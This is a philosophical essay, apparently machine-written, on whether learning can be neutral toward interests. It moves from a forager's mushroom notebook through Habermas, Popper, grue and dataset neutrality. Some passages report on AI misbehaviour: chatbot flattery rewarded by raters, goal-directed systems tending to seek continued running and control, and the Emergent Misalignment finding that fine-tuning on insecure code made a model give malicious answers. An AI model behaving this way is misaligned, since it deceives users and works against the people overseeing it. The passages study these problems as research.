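# Whether Learning from Data Can Be Free of the Learner's Interests and Objectives

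## What the question asks

A learner is any human, animal or machine whose later behaviour or beliefs depend on data it has received, such as a spam filter or a child who has touched a hot stove. The question is whether what a learner comes to do or believe can depend on the data alone, or whether somebody's wants and purposes must also shape it. Philosophers of science have long asked this, and people who build AI systems have recently taken it up for practical reasons.

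A bold recent answer comes from LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of LawZero's plans from March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that understanding, however deep or broad, "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". They take physics as their model. Gravity acts the same way whoever is affected, and they want to build a predictor that likewise has no stake in what happens. The opposing claim is that all learning serves some interest. Habermas (1970) made this claim about the sciences in *Knowledge and interest*, arguing that each kind of science has a fundamental interest guiding it.

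These apparently contradictory claims may be compatible, because "interest" and "serves" can each mean several things. A small example helps to separate these meanings.

### A forager and her notebook

A forager is new to a wood. For each mushroom she finds, she records the colour and shape of the cap and, once the neighbours have told her, whether it is poisonous or safe. She also records how many basketfuls each patch yields. People test learning programs on similar records. *Mushroom* (1987), a dataset from the University of California, Irvine, describes 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species, using 22 features such as cap colour and odour. The descriptions come from a field guide that gives no simple rule for telling which mushrooms are edible, so a program has to find any pattern in the records.

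Suppose the forager wants to know how dangerous the red caps are, and takes only two possibilities seriously: that 80% of the red caps in this wood are poisonous, or that 20% are. Before she opens the notebook she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Those starting probabilities are her prior. The notebook has three red caps in it, two poisonous and then one safe. If 80% are poisonous, and each find is independent of the others, the chance of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If 20% are, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior probability by the chance of the data under that hypothesis, and then to rescale so that the results add up to one:

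(0.5 × 0.128) / (0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.032) = 0.8

So the 80% hypothesis now has a probability of 0.8, and the other hypothesis has 0.2. These are her posterior probabilities, the ones she holds after taking the data into account. The chance that the next red cap she meets is poisonous is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

She could also give the notebook to a computer program. The program contains a model, a formula with adjustable numbers that takes the description of a mushroom and returns the probability that it is poisonous. Training adjusts those numbers to reduce the total penalty over the records, and the rule that sets the penalty for each possible error is called the loss function. A common choice is log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. An output of 0.68 has a penalty of 0.39 if the mushroom is poisonous and 1.14 if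 it is safe. If 68% of such mushrooms are poisonous, an output of 0.68 has the lowest average penalty, which is why statisticians regard log loss as a way to get honest probabilities.

The model converts the description of a mushroom into intermediate numbers, called its representation of the mushroom, and uses them to compute the output. If shape makes no difference to whether a mushroom is poisonous in these records, the trained model may have nearly the same representation for flat and conical red caps, even though the notebook records them as different.

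### Whose interest

The designer's interests are what the people who build or use a learner hope to get from it. The training objective is the quantity that a training procedure pushes the model to increase or reduce, which in the forager's program is the log loss over the notebook. The learner's own goals are the preferences over outcomes that it has and acts on. These three are easy to confuse when the forager does the sums herself, because she is both designer and learner. They are easier to tell apart when the program does them, because she wants to eat safely, the training lowers log loss, and nothing in such a small formula looks like a goal of its own.

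Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces flattery by chatbots to a mismatch between what developers want and what their training rewards. Developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and an answer that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than a true one.

It is just as uncertain whether a system adopts its training objective as its own goal. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind much of current AI training, a numerical reward scores the system's actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that one might assume the system then adopts the reward as its own goal. Bengio thinks such systems keep behaving after training as if the rewards were still coming. He adds that they may pick up other goals by imitation, since the people who wrote their training text were pursuing goals of their own.

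There is also no agreed way to identify a learner's own goals. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), some researchers infer goals from what a system does and others look for them in its internal states, but both groups assume they can list the candidate goals and specify them well enough to test for them. Of the three senses of "interest", the learner's own goals are the hardest to identify, and they are also the ones LawZero most wants to exclude.

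Separating these senses weakens one argument that all learning is interested. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, holds that learning differs from other kinds of change because it involves improvement, at least on average or in the long run, as measured by an objective function, a rule for scoring performance. A robot's joints change as they wear out, but this is not learning because they do not get better at anything. This seems right, and it means that learning requires some standard of better and worse, but that standard can be accuracy. The forager's program satisfies Gershman's condition because it improves as measured by log loss, yet it has no preference about whether the mushrooms are poisonous. Gershman also distinguishes objectives imposed from outside, which apply in the same way to any agent, from those that depend on the agent's own internal state.

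### What an interest can do

An interest can cause someone to learn. The forager would not have bought a notebook if she had no use for mushrooms, and even idle curiosity is a kind of interest. It is trivially true in this sense that people learn because of their interests, but this doesn't imply that their interests affect what they learn. A poisoner who borrowed the notebook and started with the same two hypotheses at even odds would also arrive at 0.68.

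The claim that learning serves an interest is also harmless if it means only that somebody benefits. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* sets out a scheme by the philosopher of science Zina Ward, which lists four ways for a value to bear on a scientific judgement: as a reason that moves the scientist, as a reason that justifies the judgement, as a cause of it, or as an effect. Almost any finding has effects that somebody cares about. The figure of 0.68, for example, is useful to both the cook and the poisoner, though neither of them influenced it.

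An interest can also select which questions get an answer. The cook asks about poison, a market trader asks about yield, and a dyer might care only about colour. Their answers don't conflict, so this influence may seem harmless too. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, expects everyone in the debate to grant that values help decide which problems people use machine learning for. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly accept that human science is rightly "situated", meaning that the questions and concerns of human life shape it, and they claim disinterest only for their machine.

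The open question is how far the effects of selection reach. Elliott cites work in which values that influence the choice of questions also come to influence how the answers are judged. This could happen in the wood if everybody asks about poison and nobody about yield, because the records of yield will stay thin and the answers about yield will be worse. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) makes a more radical proposal about representations. A person crossing a busy road needs to encode where the crossing is and what the pedestrian signal shows, while a person hailing a taxi on the same road needs to encode which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon argue that for living agents there is typically no underlying correct encoding, because what counts as a good one depends on the goal of the moment. If they are right, agents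 do not first describe the world and then evaluate it. The example alone does not show this, though, because two people can attend to different parts of one street without disagreeing about anything in it.

Finally, an interest can change the answer to a fixed question, and this is the serious charge. One can test for it by keeping the question and the records the same, swapping one interest for another, and seeing whether the answer changes. Fornasiere and colleagues give a case where it does. They say that a classifier trained with plain log likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) is not goal-directed, whereas one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. If the forager, frightened of poison, doubles the penalty for every error on a poisonous mushroom, the output with the lowest average loss becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the true proportion that are poisonous. For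 *p* = 0.68, the program will then report about 0.81, even though her question is still how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous.

It is less clear that the classifier itself has the preference, since it does nothing to bring about one outcome over another. The forager has the fear and wrote it into the training objective. Fornasiere and colleagues here treat a fact about that objective as a fact about the learner's own goals.

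A learner's interests can also enter through the prior. A mushroom seller who would like the red caps to be harmless might begin at nine to one in favour of the 20% hypothesis, and after the same three records would put the chance of poison in the next red cap at about 0.38. The seller and the forager both applied Bayes' rule to the same data but started from different priors, and the three records cannot settle whose prior was better. More generally, Johnson points out that a finite body of data is always consistent with more than one conclusion, so every learner needs some assumption that the data did not supply. Philosophers of science debating the value-free ideal have disagreed about whether such assumptions have to carry anybody's interests or could rest on considerations of truth alone.

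The test can be hard to apply because the question may change. The field guide behind UCI's mushroom dataset lists each species as edible, poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended, and the compilers merged the unknowns with the poisonous. The merger suits anyone deciding what to eat but would mislead a toxicologist. If the merged column is headed "poisonous", an interest has changed the answer. The same entries would be correct under the heading "not known to be safe", and the interest would only have selected a different question. Much of the argument over neutral learning involves redescribing the question in this way, which is legitimate as long as whoever uses the answer knows which question it belongs to.

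The question is about what is possible. Johnson separates three questions: whether the algorithms in use are free of human values (they plainly aren't, given the social patterns in their data), whether their engineers at least make value-free design choices, and whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to worldly pressures, could produce a value-free algorithm. LawZero's "can be disentangled" claim is about the third question, so examples of biased datasets or profit-seeking companies do not refute it, though they may show how far off the ideal is.

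### Why the answer matters for AI

A system with goals of its own has reasons to do things that nobody asked for. According to Bengio, almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, knows more and controls more of its surroundings, so a capable system with goals will tend to pursue these things whatever its ultimate goal. If knowledge always came with goals, more knowledgeable machines would be more dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on the possibility of having knowledge without goals, in which case even a very capable predictor need not have any. The paper distinguishes predicting what agents will do from being an agent, and calls a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

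Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would deny that a learner without goals could be intelligent. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that having a goal "is the essence of intelligence". When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next word, Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting the words does not influence them. His position is partly a matter of definition, since he takes intelligence to be the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A comment on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that even under this definition the goals could be somebody else's, as with an intelligent servant.

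Sutton's more substantial argument is that without a goal, there is no right answer to correct a learner against. But in the same conversation he allows an exception for someone who predicts an event and then sees what happens, because that person has a ground truth to check against. This exception covers the forager's program and would also cover LawZero's predictor, at least for events that somebody eventually observes.

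Bengio and colleagues also address the practical worry that a competitive system would have to act, since it would need to run experiments, look things up and ask questions. They propose putting these actions in separate code that people can inspect, so that the predictor itself does not act.

For safety, then, the learner's own goals matter most. A predictor could be slanted by a loss function that reflects the forager's fear of poison, or a prior that reflects the seller's optimism, without being an agent or having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues still treat the older dispute about neutral knowledge as relevant to AI safety. Their safety argument includes a neutral construction of the predictor's target, meaning that the prior and the dataset should be purely epistemic inputs. They also acknowledge a separate concern that someone might engineer either one so that even a perfectly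 honest posterior steers its users towards harm.

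## Choosing what to observe and how to classify it

Before recording any data, the forager decided to observe mushrooms rather than beetles or bark, and to give her notebook columns for cap colour and shape. She could not have based these decisions on her data, because she had none yet. Several philosophers have argued that such decisions always require an interest. If they are right, learning stops being neutral before the first observation.

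### Why observation might need an interest

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James criticized the British empiricists for treating experience as something passively received. He said that millions of things reach his senses but never enter his experience because they don't interest him, and wrote, "My experience is what I agree to attend to." His target was Herbert Spencer, whom he read as picturing a creature as clay on which experience rains down, leaving the deepest marks where most drops fall. James argued that if Spencer were right, creatures surrounded by the same things would all end up with the same mind, given enough time. Dogs bred for generations in the Vatican would then become connoisseurs of sculpture, whereas James thought it obvious that they would become experts on the smells at the bases of the pedestals.

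Nobody has run this experiment, but he is probably right about the dogs. Their interests may not explain the result, however. A dog has a far better sense of smell than a person and sees fine detail less well, so it would notice smells more readily than marble even if it cared about both equally.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made this a point of logic in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). He recalls opening a lecture to physics students in Vienna in the late 1920s by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He also tells of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society to use as scientific evidence. Popper concluded that one can profitably collect beetles but not observations. Elsewhere he contrasted two pictures of the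 mind, a bucket that sense impressions gradually fill and a searchlight that illuminates only what it is pointed at. Ter Hark's *Popper's Theory of the Searchlight* (2009) traces the searchlight view to the psychologist Otto Selz.

Carl Hempel, in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), imagined a scientist who begins by collecting all the facts. The scientist could not finish before the end of the world, and even the facts so far are endless, since they include the shape of every grain of sand in every desert. Hempel argued that collecting only the relevant facts requires a hypothesis for them to be relevant to. A doctor who asks what causes a fever can decide what to measure only after forming a hypothesis, such as that doctors carry the disease on their hands.

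One can put the argument as follows:

1. A learner can record only some of the facts within its reach.
2. Those facts do not settle which of them it records.
3. So something else settles it.
4. Only an interest could do so.
5. So what a learner records depends on an interest.

Hempel's example of the grains of sand makes it hard to deny that recording is selective, and Popper's example of the students shows that something must determine which facts in a lecture room get observed. The argument depends on the further premise that only an interest could do the selecting, which seems to be false. Popper says that a point of view may be a system of expectations, anticipations, assumptions or interests, so interest is one candidate among several. Hempel's scientist selects by hypothesis, and what a dog selects depends partly on its sense of smell. Selection can also be random. The forager could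 divide her map of the wood into squares and roll dice to decide which to search. Her wishes would still explain why she was looking for mushrooms, but they would have no influence on which squares she visited. If we called all of these things interests, "interest" would mean whatever does the selecting, and we could infer nothing from the conclusion about what anybody wants.

Popper saw that his argument risked being circular, since expectations usually come from earlier observations. He compared this to the question of the hen and the egg, and answered that every hypothesis is preceded by an earlier kind of hypothesis, going back to inborn expectations. A newborn baby, for example, "expects" food in the sense that it is ready to respond to it. This expectation plainly comes from a need, but Popper adds that it may be mistaken, because the baby's parents may abandon it.

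He also thought a machine could learn laws by repetition in a toy world of coloured counters, but that its makers must first decide what its world consists of, which things in it count as alike and what kinds of law it can find. This seems right about the forager's program, which can only work with the columns she gave it. The designer then does the selecting instead of the learner, and the designer's choice can matter a good deal. According to the notes distributed with UCI's mushroom records, a rule that uses odour alone classifies about 98.5% of the specimens correctly. The forager has no column for odour, so her program cannot find this rule, the best available answer to her question, although her choice of columns has not slanted what the notebook implies about colour.

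### Three mushrooms

A learner has to decide what to look at, and it also has to treat some of the things it sees as alike. Popper describes an experiment in which puppies sniffed a lit cigarette once and ran off. A few days later, they ran away sneezing at the sight of a cigarette or even a rolled-up piece of white paper. The puppies took the paper as a repetition of the cigarette, though another animal, such as a spider, might not have. David Hume had explained expectations as a result of repetition. Popper replied that no two events are exactly the same, so a learner must already have a point of view from which events count as similar before one can count as a repetition of another.

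A learner cannot avoid taking a point of view by judging similarity only by how many properties things share. Satosi Watanabe proved that this method makes an ugly duckling and a swan exactly as similar as two swans, and he named the result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

Three mushrooms can serve as an example: A is red and flat, B is red and conical, and C is brown and flat. Each mushroom can be in or out of a class, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes, all of which can be described in words.

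| Members | A description that fits exactly these |
|---|---|
| none | red all over and brown all over |
| A | red and flat |
| B | conical |
| C | brown |
| A and B | red |
| A and C | flat |
| B and C | brown or conical |
| A, B and C | mushroom |

A and B share exactly two classes, because a class that contains both can either include C or leave it out. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. With *n* mushrooms, each of the *n* − 2 outside a given pair can be in or out, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ classes, and no pair is more alike than any other by this count.

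Logic alone doesn't support the objection that "brown or conical" isn't a real property. Nor does it support the conclusion from the forager's columns that B and C have nothing in common, though that conclusion seems right. People who had the word "flat" and a single word, "blick", for things that are brown or conical could define our "red" among these three mushrooms as "not both blick and flat", and to them "red" would be the contrived description.

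In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers whether a stricter account of properties would help. David Armstrong, for instance, allowed "and" properties but no "or" or "not" properties. If red and flat are both real properties and mushroom A has both, then "red and flat" is a real property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and flat", and Armstrong rules out properties built with "or" from two different ones. So "red" and "red and flat" would have to be the same property, and by the same argument "flat" would be the same property as "red and flat". Each mushroom would then have at most one property, and no two different mushrooms would resemble each other.

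Blumson's remedy is to weight the properties. If "red" counts three times and every other class once, the pair A and B scores four and the other two pairs score two each. If "flat" counts three times instead, A and C become the closest pair. The three mushrooms themselves provide no reason to prefer either set of weights.

Philosophers who accept weights disagree about whether the weights depend on interests. Blumson contrasts David Lewis, for whom the weights measure how natural a property objectively is, with Nelson Goodman, for whom they measure how important it is to somebody. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) suggests weighting each class by the length of a computer program that generates it, with shorter programs getting more weight. That rule does not refer to what anyone wants, although the length of a program depends on the programming language. Watanabe's theorem establishes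 that similarity needs weights, but it does not settle whether those weights must depend on someone's interests.

### Grue

Goodman reached a similar result by thinking about prediction. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The records therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules lead to different predictions about the first emerald dug up after that date.

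One objection to "grue" is that it is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date and found blue, and to green things not examined before then. People who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so the date would appear in the definition of our word rather than theirs. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of a single relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

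Saying that future emeralds will resemble past ones doesn't help either. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of an essay he published in the early 1970s, Goodman (2020) argues that the future will resemble the past in one way or another whatever happens. If a physicist's measurements lie on a straight line, the next point could fall anywhere on the graph and some curve would still run through all of them. Goodman compares similarity to motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. Which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike, for example, depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may compare their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

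The luggage and emerald cases seem to differ, however. The pilot and the passenger have different interests, but they can agree about the weight and destination of every bag. Someone who expects green emeralds and someone who expects grue ones disagree about the colour of the same stone. Grue is therefore the more serious threat to neutral learning, because the choice of categories changes the answer to a fixed question. Yet that choice is hard to trace to anyone's interests. A jeweller who would make a fortune from blue emeralds has no better reason than anyone else to expect grue ones. The puzzle illustrates Johnson's point that finite data always leave more than one conclusion open, a lesson people also draw from the no-free-lunch theorems about learning algorithms.

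Philosophers have tried to show that "green" is objectively a better word than "grue". *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes one of the most popular attempts. A green emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. This captures something odd about grue. But a speaker of the grue language could reply that the unexamined emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue. It isn't obvious how to answer this without assuming that colours are what stay the same.

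Titelbaum, in *Not Enough There There*, thinks that the trouble affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, and that distinguishing natural from non-natural properties does not remove it. One reason to agree is that a learner would have to know which properties were natural before it could use the distinction, and its evidence about which ones were natural would raise the same puzzle. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, blames the idea that things are similar because they share a property or fall under the same word, and argues for a different account of similarity. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in far more of their past predictions. This bases the weights on a community's habits, which may or may not reflect its interests.

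### Whether the world can supply the weights

A naturalist would say that good categories already exist in the forager's wood. Once she recognises a death cap by its white gills and the bag at the base of its stem, she can also predict the colour of its spores and the poison in its flesh. She can predict very little else from knowing that a mushroom is "brown or conical". A learner could weight each class by how much it helps to predict, and would then drop "brown or conical" without considering what anyone wants. W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", added that natural selection would have given animals a rough but workable sense of similarity, because those that generalised badly tended to die before they could breed.

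This is a good but incomplete reply to anyone who thinks that categories are arbitrary. Measuring how much a category helps to predict requires another count, and if gerrymandered properties are among the things to predict, Watanabe's theorem applies to that count too. Somebody or something therefore has to determine which predictions matter.

Zack Davis accepts this in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?", an essay he posted on LessWrong in 2019. He argues that a learner's values may decide which variables it wants to predict, but that once it has chosen them, the best categories depend on how things are distributed in the world. Suppose there are 100 mushrooms. Of the 50 red ones, 34 are poisonous, and of the 50 brown ones, 5 are. The same mushrooms can be divided by shape into 50 flat ones, of which 20 are poisonous, and 50 conical ones, of which 19 are. If a forager sorts them by colour and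 guesses the more common outcome in each group, she makes 16 + 5 = 21 mistakes. If she sorts them by shape, she makes 20 + 19 = 39. Colour is therefore the better way to sort if she wants to predict poison, however she feels about it. If a mushroom seller dislikes the reputation of red caps and calls them all brown, anyone who relies on his labels will guess that every mushroom is safe and make 39 mistakes.

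Davis was arguing against a more permissive view that Scott Alexander had defended in a 2014 essay, "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories". Alexander pointed out that a government might sensibly group whales with fish if the same ships hunt both. Davis's principle can accommodate this example, because the government wants to predict which ships it will need, and the grouping works well for that. But even with the target fixed, the best way to sort can depend on how many groups the learner can keep track of and which mistakes matter most. People also use categories to make promises and assign rights, and how well a category serves those purposes depends on more than predictive accuracy. For a learner that only predicts, Davis seems right that an interest can determine the target without also determining the categories.

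John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes further and, if true, would make the choice of target less important. Wentworth set it out on LessWrong in 2021 as three claims: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description; these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and a wide range of other learners would arrive at roughly the same ones. The standard example is a gas. Collisions scramble the details of its enormous number of molecules' motion so quickly that an observer across the room can predict little about the gas beyond what can be predicted from its temperature, pressure and volume. An engineer and a meteorologist both need the temperature of a gas, even though they study it for different purposes.

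If Wentworth is right, at least those learners with rich enough experience would converge in something like the way James thought absurd. James's example of the dogs is consistent with this. They learn different categories from the custodians, but a dog with a reason to study sculpture and the eyes and brain to do it might well group the statues as the custodians do. The hypothesis is less convincing where small details have large effects at a distance, as when a single mutation changes the course of an epidemic, because a short summary then leaves out something that matters. Convergence also depends on what a learner can interact with. Slugs can eat death caps without harm. A slug with a scientific education might agree with the forager about which mushrooms are death caps, and even about which ones kill humans, but it would have had no reason to develop the second category itself. Researchers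 can measure how far separately trained AI systems converge.

### Habermas's stronger thesis

All these replies treat successful prediction as the test of a good category. Jürgen Habermas would say that this test already reflects an interest. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968, English translation 1971), he named three interests that guide the sciences and traced them to the way humans live. A technical interest in predicting and controlling things guides the natural sciences and comes from the need to work. A practical interest in mutual understanding guides history and the interpretation of texts and comes from living together through language. An emancipatory interest guides psychoanalysis and the criticism of ideology, which aim to free people from constraints they have mistaken for facts of nature.

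Habermas held that these interests not only motivate research but also constitute the kinds of knowledge in question. The technical interest determines what natural science can study, namely things people can measure and manipulate, and what counts as establishing a claim about them, namely a test others can repeat. His thesis is therefore hard to examine by changing the interest while keeping the question fixed, because he thinks a different interest would bring a different kind of question.

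Critics found the argument circular. Habermas explained the three interests by the natural history of the human species, but natural history is itself a science, and on his account the technical interest shapes all its findings. Nature therefore seems to be both the source of that interest and something we know only through it. Thomas McCarthy pressed this difficulty in *The Critical Theory of Jürgen Habermas* (1978).

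Some sciences also fit the scheme badly, because nobody can manipulate a dinosaur or a distant galaxy. Habermas could reply that palaeontologists and astronomers rely on physics and chemistry, which people do test by manipulating things. But this would only show that an interest in control helped to shape their methods. A claim about when the dinosaurs died out can still be true whether or not it helps anyone to control anything.

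Habermas accepted a separate objection to the emancipatory interest. He had used "reflection" both for working out what makes knowledge possible and for freeing oneself from a particular illusion. A philosopher can work out the conditions of knowledge and be no freer afterwards, so reason's reflection on itself does not prove that it has an interest in emancipation.

He made his most important concession in a 1973 postscript, where he separated how people come to experience a domain of objects from whether a particular statement about those objects is true. Interests affect how the domain is constituted, while the truth of a statement depends on the reasons people can give for and against it. By the 1980s he had largely replaced the theory of interests with a theory of communication. The weaker thesis that remains is compatible with neutral answers, since an interest in prediction gives the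 forager no reason to prefer one number to another.

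## Whether a dataset can be neutral

Suppose the forager has settled on her columns and filled her notebook, and a stranger now wants to learn from it. The stranger might ask whether the data are neutral. People mean at least four different things by this:

- The record is complete, so nobody chose what to leave out.
- The records are a representative sample of some population.
- Somebody has taken out the value-laden content, such as moral judgements and political opinions.
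- The content has nothing to do with the trait that a learner might pick up from it.

A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### A complete record

No instrument could produce a record complete enough to remove the worry about selection. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, points out that anyone who measures something has to choose what magnification to use, how often to take a reading, and whether to treat the thing as a category, a rank or a quantity. More sensors would not remove these choices.

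The forager could set a more modest goal and fill in every column for every mushroom in the wood. She would still lose information, because each entry has to fit its column. The common ink cap is good to eat but makes people ill if they drink alcohol with it, and her notebook only allows "poisonous" or "safe".

The information scientist Melanie Feinberg argues in *Everyday Adventures with Unruly Data* (2022) that people make data through many small decisions to treat different things as the same. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in "The Limits of Data" (2024) why people accept losing those differences. Data have to be useful to strangers who don't know the circumstances, so collectors remove whatever makes sense only in its original context. A teacher's written comments on an essay tell the student a lot, but a university cannot average them the way it averages letter grades. An employer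 who has never met the teacher can compare those grade averages.

Nguyen is probably right that standard categories tend to suit institutions that compare things from a distance, but that doesn't mean every entry is slanted. The missing note about alcohol matters to someone planning to eat ink caps for dinner, but not to someone counting how many grow in each patch.

### The theory-free ideal

Some machine learning enthusiasts have hoped that with enough data, nobody would need to start with any ideas about it. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, announced "the end of theory" in 2008. Andrews also cites a 2019 document by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, which describes the usual scientific use of machine learning as a search for hidden patterns that ignores where the data came from and what scientists already know. Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal, by analogy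 with the value-free ideal. "Theory" here includes any knowledge or conception of the thing under study.

Andrews argues that the ideal is incoherent, because nobody can generalise from data without background assumptions, and that trying to follow it leads to bad science. Two case studies support the second claim.

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers used biology at almost every stage. They gave it related sequences from many species, because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together probably touch when the protein folds. They also gave it the known structures of similar proteins. The network refines two tables, one of aligned sequences and one of relations between pairs of amino acids, using each to update the other in 48 successive blocks. The loss function penalises amino acids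 that point the wrong way and, late in training, chemical bonds with impossible geometry. The designers then compared the predictions with structures that other scientists had found by experiment.

The second case comes from single-cell transcriptomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, sometimes millions of them. Researchers often compress these measurements to a few dozen dimensions, compress them again to two, and look for groups of cells in the resulting plot. They recommend this procedure as free from human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The plot hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist. Chari and Pachter recommended deciding in advance which features of the cells matter and designing the plot to preserve them.

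Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reply that people can build and train accurate models with little or no theory of the subject. They contrast machine learning with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Nobody could write its equations without some idea of how infection works. But an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees, because what matters to the engineer is the format of the images. Termine and colleagues call this kind of model-building "theory-indifferent", meaning that theory may help but isn't required. They accept that AlphaFold draws heavily on biology, but think this shows only that theory can be useful.

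They also complain that Andrews sometimes says machine learning should use theory and sometimes says it must. This complaint seems fair about the case studies, which support "should" much better than "must".

But Termine and colleagues reach their conclusion partly by treating data collection and labelling as work that comes before model-building. For example, somebody had to diagnose the patients whose scans the engineer used. Termine and colleagues accept that theory gets into the trained model through such labels, and call this "theory-infection". So the two sides disagree much more about models than about datasets.

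Data can reflect a theory without reflecting anyone's interests. The fact that positions in a protein that mutate together tend to touch is equally useful to rival drug companies. Interests do enter when someone designs a category for a purpose, as when the compilers of the mushroom dataset counted species of unknown edibility as poisonous. An engineer who knows nothing about mushrooms could train an accurate model on those labels and would be unlikely to notice that choice. Andrews takes no position on whether science can be free of values.

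### Representative of what?

A sample can only be representative of some population, and the choice of population can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 80% of the red caps in the wood grow under the birches, where 80% of them are poisonous, and the other 20% grow beside the path, where only 20% are. In the wood as a whole, the proportion that are poisonous is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

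But people mostly pick mushrooms where it is easy to walk. If three quarters of the red caps they pick come from beside the path, the proportion of picked red caps that are poisonous is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

A botanist would want the first figure and a doctor the second. Neither sample is biased, because each suits a different question. But if the forager publishes only "red caps: 68% poisonous", the figure will mislead the doctor. UCI's specimens are hypothetical and don't come from any wood, so they can't provide either figure.

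The forager can help both readers by adding a column for where each mushroom grew. The botanist and the doctor can then weight the two places as they like. This works only for differences she thought to record.

Even a representative sample gives the most accurate estimates for the largest group. If the forager picks 100 red caps at random from the whole wood, about 80 will come from under the birches and 20 from beside the path. The standard error of a proportion *p* estimated from *n* specimens, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 4.5 percentage points for the birches and 8.9 for the path, so someone who gathers only beside the path gets an estimate half as precise. The forager could pick 50 from each place instead, but then her sample would no longer be representative of the wood. The same choice arises whenever a dataset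 about people includes a small minority, and whether it is fair to give the largest group the most accuracy is not a statistical question.

### Taking the values out

It is difficult to make data neutral by deleting value judgements, because it is often unclear what to delete. The word "poisonous", for example, both describes a mushroom and warns people not to eat it. An experiment with computer code suggests that deleting the obvious value judgements can also make matters worse.

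In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to human interests. Some fine-tuned models praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

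The original researchers also made two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either control gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

So the insecure code alone did not determine the effect. The researchers' explanation is that the educational request makes the code compatible with good intentions. Training makes the assistant's answers in the data more probable. A helpful assistant would already be likely to provide vulnerable code to a user who asked for it to show a class. But if the user asked for working code, one way to make the insecure answer more probable is to make the assistant more malicious in general.

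This complicates any attempt to neutralise data by removing talk of values and purposes. If an editor who wanted only code deleted the explanations about teaching and the explicit requests for vulnerabilities, the result would be much like the dataset that caused the problem.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the explanation by keeping the insecure answers and changing the text before them. They began each training example with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and left it out when testing. Misalignment fell sharply. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that did not mention errors failed. They think a suitable instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

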